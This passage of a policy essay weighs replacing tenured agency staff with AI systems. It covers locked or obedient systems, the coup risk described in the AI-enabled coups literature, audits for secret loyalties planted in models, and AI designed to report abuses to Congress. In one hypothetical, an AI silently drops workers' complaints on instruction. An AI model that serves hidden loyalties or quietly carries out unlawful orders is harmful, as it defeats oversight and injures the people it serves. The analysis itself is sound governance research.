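| AI system that follows current instructions | 25p | 25 + 25(1 − p) |
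| AI system locked at 3 | 0 | 50 |

In this example, a system that obeys current instructions has no aims of its own, so bureaucratic drift disappears and coalitional drift is as large as it can be. The results are the same as for the responsive agency, so both sides again do better with tenured staff if p is above 0.32, though the side in office would find the obedient system convenient.

A coalition would like the locked system most, because it has no staff who could drift from the coalition's goals and nothing a successor could redirect. Its rival would hate it. The two could agree to lock the system at 5, which would have the same effect as the tenured staff. But many compromises pass only because nobody states them, and the two sides would have to state this one openly.

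Locking a system against change is difficult because companies retire old models, contracts end, and a model trained on last decade's workplaces will miss new hazards. A later president could also stop using it, unless a statute required him to continue. The developer would determine much of what lasts, because a new government can change a model's instructions in a day but usually can't change its underlying tendencies. If one company's model ranked inspections, screened benefit claims and sorted job applications, its tendencies would affect all three under every president until the government bought another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also recommend that AI companies audit models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions or training that would make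 a model serve someone other than its apparent owner.

#### Staff who can refuse

Their larger concern is the illegal seizure of power, for which a leader has always needed other people. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that dependence. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise argue that AI could remove a leader's dependence on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce. Human officials have their own moral and political commitments, may fear prosecution under the next president, and can talk to the press. The 2026 agenda lists the Abu Ghraib prison abuses and the Pentagon Papers among the cases that came to light because employees spoke up, and predicts that agencies will build AI systems to keep government secrets.

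The evidence for this is historical and concerns people. Nobody has yet observed a government staffed largely by AI, and the claim that such systems would obey unlawful orders by default is inferred from how companies build and sell them. The historical evidence is also mixed. Soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib before another soldier reported them. Staff refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but an agency that replaces its inspectors' supervisors with a ranking system loses it without anyone having decided to give it up.

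At a regulator like OSHA, the loss would show up in cases much smaller than a coup. A supervisor told to shelve workers' complaints might warn the union or leave a memo in the file for an inspector general to find. An AI system given the same instruction would leave the complaints off its list without alerting anyone.

Designers could build some of this back in. In their agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically report abuses to Congress, send committees regular updates, or comply with court orders without waiting for an official's approval. These are new forms of McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms, and Moe's objection applies to them too. Some members of Congress who receive the reports may want the agency to do less, and the reports would give them a detailed record of every inspection to complain about.

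Such features would protect people only if the next government could not remove them, and that requires a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a law barring AI agents from certain government roles unless they demonstrably follow the law. Rozenshtein expects presidents to veto limits on their own power, and he observes that both parties want presidential power when they hold it. That might change shortly before an election the governing party expects to lose. The New Dealers accepted the limits in the Administrative Procedure Act once they expected their opponents to control the agencies, and a party that had filled the government with obedient AI systems would have the same reason to restrain them.

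The courts might not uphold the statute. Since the ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, Congress can no longer stop a president from dismissing most commissioners, and it is unclear how far the ruling's reasoning extends to software. Congress controls what agencies may spend money on, so it could perhaps refuse to pay for systems without these features. Another question on the 2026 agenda is how far Congress can use that power to decide how the executive branch's AI behaves.
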